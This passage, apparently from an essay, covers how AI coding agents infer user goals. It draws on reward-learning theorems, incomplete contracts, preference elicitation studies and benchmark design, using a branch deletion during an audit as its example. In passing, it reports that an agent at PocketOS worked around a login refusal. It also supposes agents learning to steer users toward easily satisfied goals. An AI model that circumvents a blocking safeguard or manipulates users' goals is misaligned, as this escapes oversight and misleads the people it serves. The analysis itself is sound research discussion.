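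Dragan and colleagues address this by having the robot estimate how relevant a correction is to the goals it can represent, and learn less from one that fits none of them well. This reduced unintended learning when people worked with a real robot arm. A coding agent could do something similar if the user wrote "Put it back!" after the deletion, since none of the goals on its list would explain that message. But the message would come too late to prevent the deletion, and the original request contains no such clue because the listed goals explain it well.

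The user may not know about the audit either. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) studies people who choose a reward that would produce the right behaviour in the world as they imagine it. If they are wrong about the world, there may be no single reward that meets their expectations in both the imagined world and the real one. Here the user expects the branch to disappear without any rule being broken, which is impossible during the audit. The paper recommends looking for behaviour that meets the person's expectations in the real situation, or recognising that none exists. An agent that learned of the audit should therefore report the conflict, even though the user's request was clear.

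### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that, without further assumptions about people, an agent can't learn which goals to consider by watching what people do and choosing the simplest explanation.

They assume the observer knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation, so more data would add nothing. They write this behaviour as the policy π. The observer has to split π into a reward *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

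Every possible reward is part of some planner-reward pair compatible with the observed policy π, because an indifferent planner produces π whatever the reward. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward, including zero.

Every compatible pair also has an opposite. Define −*p* as the planner that does with any reward what *p* would do with its negative. Then

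(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose a user always deletes merged branches and keeps unmerged ones, and that keeping a branch is worth 0. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for deleting a merged branch | Reward for deleting an unmerged branch | How the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
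| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit |

An agent that served the anti-rational user's reward would delete every unmerged branch and keep the merged ones, the reverse of what the user does. Observing the user in new environments removes what Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, but it can't distinguish an anti-rational user with reward −*R* from a rational user with reward *R*, because the two behave the same way in every environment.

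The natural response is that the rational explanation is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and argue as follows:

1. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for π with one short addition, which applies the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
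2. A program for π becomes a program for the indifferent pair with another short addition, which sets the reward to zero and makes the planner always output π. So the indifferent pair is close to the simplest possible.
3. A program for (*p*, *R*) becomes a program for (−*p*, −*R*) with little more than two minus signs. So the two are about equally simple.

"About equally" means within a fixed number of bits that depends on the programming language. This is a weakness, since a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit would favour one pair by about 1,000 to 1 over another that is ten bits longer. But the theorem doesn't determine which pair the prior would favour, and it's hard to see why a reasonable language would make "take the highest" much shorter than "take the lowest".

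Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true pair is more complex than the indifferent one because it would have to describe every human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A critic could reply that people's brains contain something like goals and planning, so the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour may contain both. This reply somewhat weakens the argument about the indifferent planner, but the anti-rational explanation remains about as simple as the rational one.

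An observer that can't rule out any reward function also can't protect itself by hedging. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, for every policy the observer could follow, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function.

### Assumptions about people

Any sensible agent assumes that people usually ask for what they want, which rules out the anti-rational user. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, call such assumptions normative, and regard their result as "no reason for despair". People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond observed behaviour and a preference for simplicity. An assumption can have a good justification that doesn't come from behaviour. For example, a developer might adopt one because users agree that they want an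 agent to understand them that way.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a later defence of the argument, explains why accurate prediction can't replace such an assumption. An agent can use any of the three explanations to predict what the user will do with the next merged branch. It needs to know which one is right only when it tries to give the user what they want.

Examining how the person makes decisions might also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could read the steps of Alice's reasoning could tell them apart, if the steps mean what they appear to mean.

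An observer can infer more about a person's preferences if it assumes more about how the person behaves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero, it can in general identify only the preferred action in each situation. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can bound the error in its estimate of the whole reward, and the bound depends on how often the person visits each situation.

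Stronger assumptions are also more likely to be false. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much error a learner can afford. Let *f* be the learner's model of how rewards lead to behaviour and *g* the true process. The learner sees *g*(*R*₂), where *R*₂ is the true reward, and settles on some *R*₁ that would explain it under *f*. The central requirement for *f* to tolerate the error is that

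*f*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂) implies that *R*₁ and *R*₂ are equivalent for the purpose at hand,

for example because they rank all policies in the same order. If *f* and *g* are the same, this reduces to the sufficiency criterion from the research on reward learning.

If a learner assumes that people always act optimally, any error in its model of them can make the learned reward wrong. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about how random people are and still rank every policy correctly. But if it is even slightly wrong about how people discount the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, the learned reward can be badly off. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and show that however small these mistakes are, the error is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5, where two rewards are nearly unrelated.

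A learner can misjudge how much someone values a reward if it assumes the wrong discount factor. Suppose someone takes a reward of 5 now instead of 10 in ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth about 3.5 to them now. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.99 will conclude that the later reward can't be more than about 5.5, when it is 10.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and typical errors may be much smaller. The theorems also concern demonstrations rather than language. Still, they suggest that an agent can probably cope with not knowing how carelessly users word their requests, but that misjudging what users believe about the consequences is more dangerous. For example, an agent that knows about the audit and wrongly assumes that the user does too may take the request to delete the branch as permission to break the rule.

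### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long studied a similar problem, because no contract can cover everything that might happen. Some events are hard to foresee, and writing a clause for every foreseeable one would cost more than it was worth. Suppose a company hires a firm to clear an office and destroy the old files by Friday. A worker opens a cabinet and finds a notice that a court has ordered the company to keep the files inside. The contract doesn't mention court orders, but the worker would normally stop and call someone. If the firm shredded the files anyway, it could hardly defend itself by pointing to that omission.

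Contracts work despite their gaps because laws, courts, trade customs and common sense supply terms that nobody wrote down. Instructions to AI agents are incomplete for the same reasons, so part of what fills their gaps may also have to come from outside the instruction.

Language models have learned many human customs from text. If a developer prompted one to list reasons a company might forbid deletions, it would probably include audits and court orders. The agent could then look for a notice in the repository, or ask whether anything currently prevents deletions. It can ask that question without having guessed the exact rule, but the question won't reveal the audit if the user doesn't know about it.

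Organisations can also supply default terms that agents can read, such as a retention policy that the harness shows the agent before any deletion. They can name a person to decide cases that the policy doesn't cover, and then add each decision to the policy.

Technical limits can work even when neither the agent nor the user has heard of the rule. If the auditors lock the repository, the hosting service refuses the deletion, and the refusal reveals a gap that the agent couldn't have found in the instruction. The lock also prevents the damage, whereas courts mostly act afterward. The agent still has to treat the refusal as information rather than look for a way around it, as the agent at PocketOS reportedly did with its login problem.

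The comparison with contracts is limited because an agent doesn't face the consequences that a worker does. A worker who shreds protected files may be fired or sued, and people keep such consequences in mind when they meet a case that the contract doesn't cover. An agent's developers have to build in that caution, and they can't build in one set of implied terms that suits everybody because customs differ between companies.

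### Users without a settled goal

In other cases, the user has no settled goal to find. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that agents wrongly treat users as experts who can answer any question about what they want. Someone buying their first hiking boots can't state a preference about tread depth if they don't know that it affects which ground is safe to walk on.

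Saracay and colleagues sort a product's features by what a person needs before forming a preference. People can state a preference about some features, such as price, when asked, but for others they first need examples or an explanation. To test this, the researchers had 25 people imagine buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody stated a preference on all ten without first asking for examples or an explanation. Participants could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

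The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which agents recommend clothes, films and books to simulated shoppers. Each shopper is based on a real person, and the target is something that person bought or rated highly. The agent can talk with the shopper for up to five turns before recommending five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences formed so far. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences from the start, but when it had to draw out those preferences in conversation, the shopper ended up with the target only 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when shoppers could answer any question and 27.7% when they needed examples or explanations to form some of their preferences.

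None of the five models, which are no longer the newest, explained technical features without being asked. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm what they had already clearly stated. When the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 36% to 46%. An agent that detects an open goal may therefore need to give the user information before it asks a question. A user who doesn't know what "merged" means can't choose between the two stale branches, but might decide easily after seeing what work each deletion would destroy.

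CoShop can't show whether such an exchange discovers the user's goal or shapes it, because the researchers gave every simulated shopper a fixed target from the start. The sweater study shows that people could state a preference after an explanation, but not that a different explanation would have led them to the same preference.

The case for discovery is strongest when the agent supplies a fact. A user who learns that a branch contains the only copy of a month's work will probably want to keep the branch, and will say that they never wanted to lose work. They had the same aim all along but did not know that it required keeping the branch.

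The evidence for shaping is that people's answers depend on how they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the experiment with social security numbers and research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. "Shall I delete both?" and "Is there anything you'd like to keep?" might get different answers from the same user. If they do, the definition of identifiability no longer applies in its simple form, because it assumes that the evidence comes from a goal the user already had.

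Researchers could test this by giving similar users the same facts in different words or a different order. If the answers agree, it is reasonable to treat them as discoveries. If they don't, the agent's choice of question partly determines the outcome. An agent rewarded for satisfying users could then learn to ask questions that lead them towards easily satisfied goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar danger, in which a machine gains by changing a person's behaviour so that the person appears to have an easier goal. Their proposed test for such manipulation compares the new behaviour with the person's real reward, which the observer doesn't know.

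### Scoring agents against requirements they can't see

The hidden audit also shows why benchmark failures can be hard to interpret. If a test fails the agent for deleting the merged branch, the failure could reflect a fault in the agent or in the instruction. The same doubt applies to *AM-Bench*'s result that no run succeeded when the constraints were missing.

*Relic* (2026) covers such cases with a rule that a benchmark may hide its test cases but not its requirements. If the public specification calls for support of all valid JSON, a common data format, the benchmark can fairly test an agent's program on a JSON file the agent hasn't seen, but if the specification asks for JSON and another format, CSV, the benchmark can't fairly test a third. By this rule, the audit test is invalid because nothing available to the agent supports the requirement.

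Other benchmark designers apply similar standards. For *BackendForge* (2026), a review agent checked proposed tests that the existing reference program had failed. It removed 113, most often because they read too much into the task, made unsupported demands or relied on gaps in the written specification. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* (2026) are also meant to add no requirements to the specification, although its designers warn that a finite set of tests can't certify that a program meets all of it.

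The best argument for this restraint is that hidden requirements can penalize agents for a reasonable reading. If two competent people could read a request differently, a benchmark that accepts only one of those readings partly measures luck. Agents trained on it may also learn to guess what benchmark designers usually want, or to ask about everything.

Users often leave out requirements, and some of these omissions do the most damage. A benchmark that tests only requirements supported by the written instructions would give a perfect score to an agent that deletes records during an audit, if nothing in the instructions ruled that out. People also expect a competent colleague to know many things that nobody writes down. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, notes that omitting a requirement is harmless when the writer and reader share the background that makes it obvious. When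 they don't, it classes the requirement as ambiguous and attributes the failure to the prompt rather than the program.

It is hard to tell from agents' behaviour whether they share that background. *TestJack* points out that an agent may recognise an unstated requirement and skip it because its training gave no credit for anything the tests didn't check. So a requirement may be clear even if many agents ignore it. Giving the same request and context to experienced people would be a better check. If most of them also deleted the branch, the agent's deletion would be poor evidence against it, but still a good reason to change how the company announces its audits.

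Both sides have a point, because they want to measure different things. Relic's rule suits a test of the agent's skill, while hidden requirements suit a test of how much harm the user, agent and harness would do together. A benchmark could measure both by running the audit task in several versions. In one, the rule would be in a file that the agent could read, and in another, the user would know the rule and mention it if asked. Failures in either version would count against the agent. In a third version, nobody the agent could reach would know the rule. The benchmark would then record the damage without counting it against the agent, and could test whether a lock or a delay prevented it. A final version with no audit would show how often the same precautions interfered with a harmless request.
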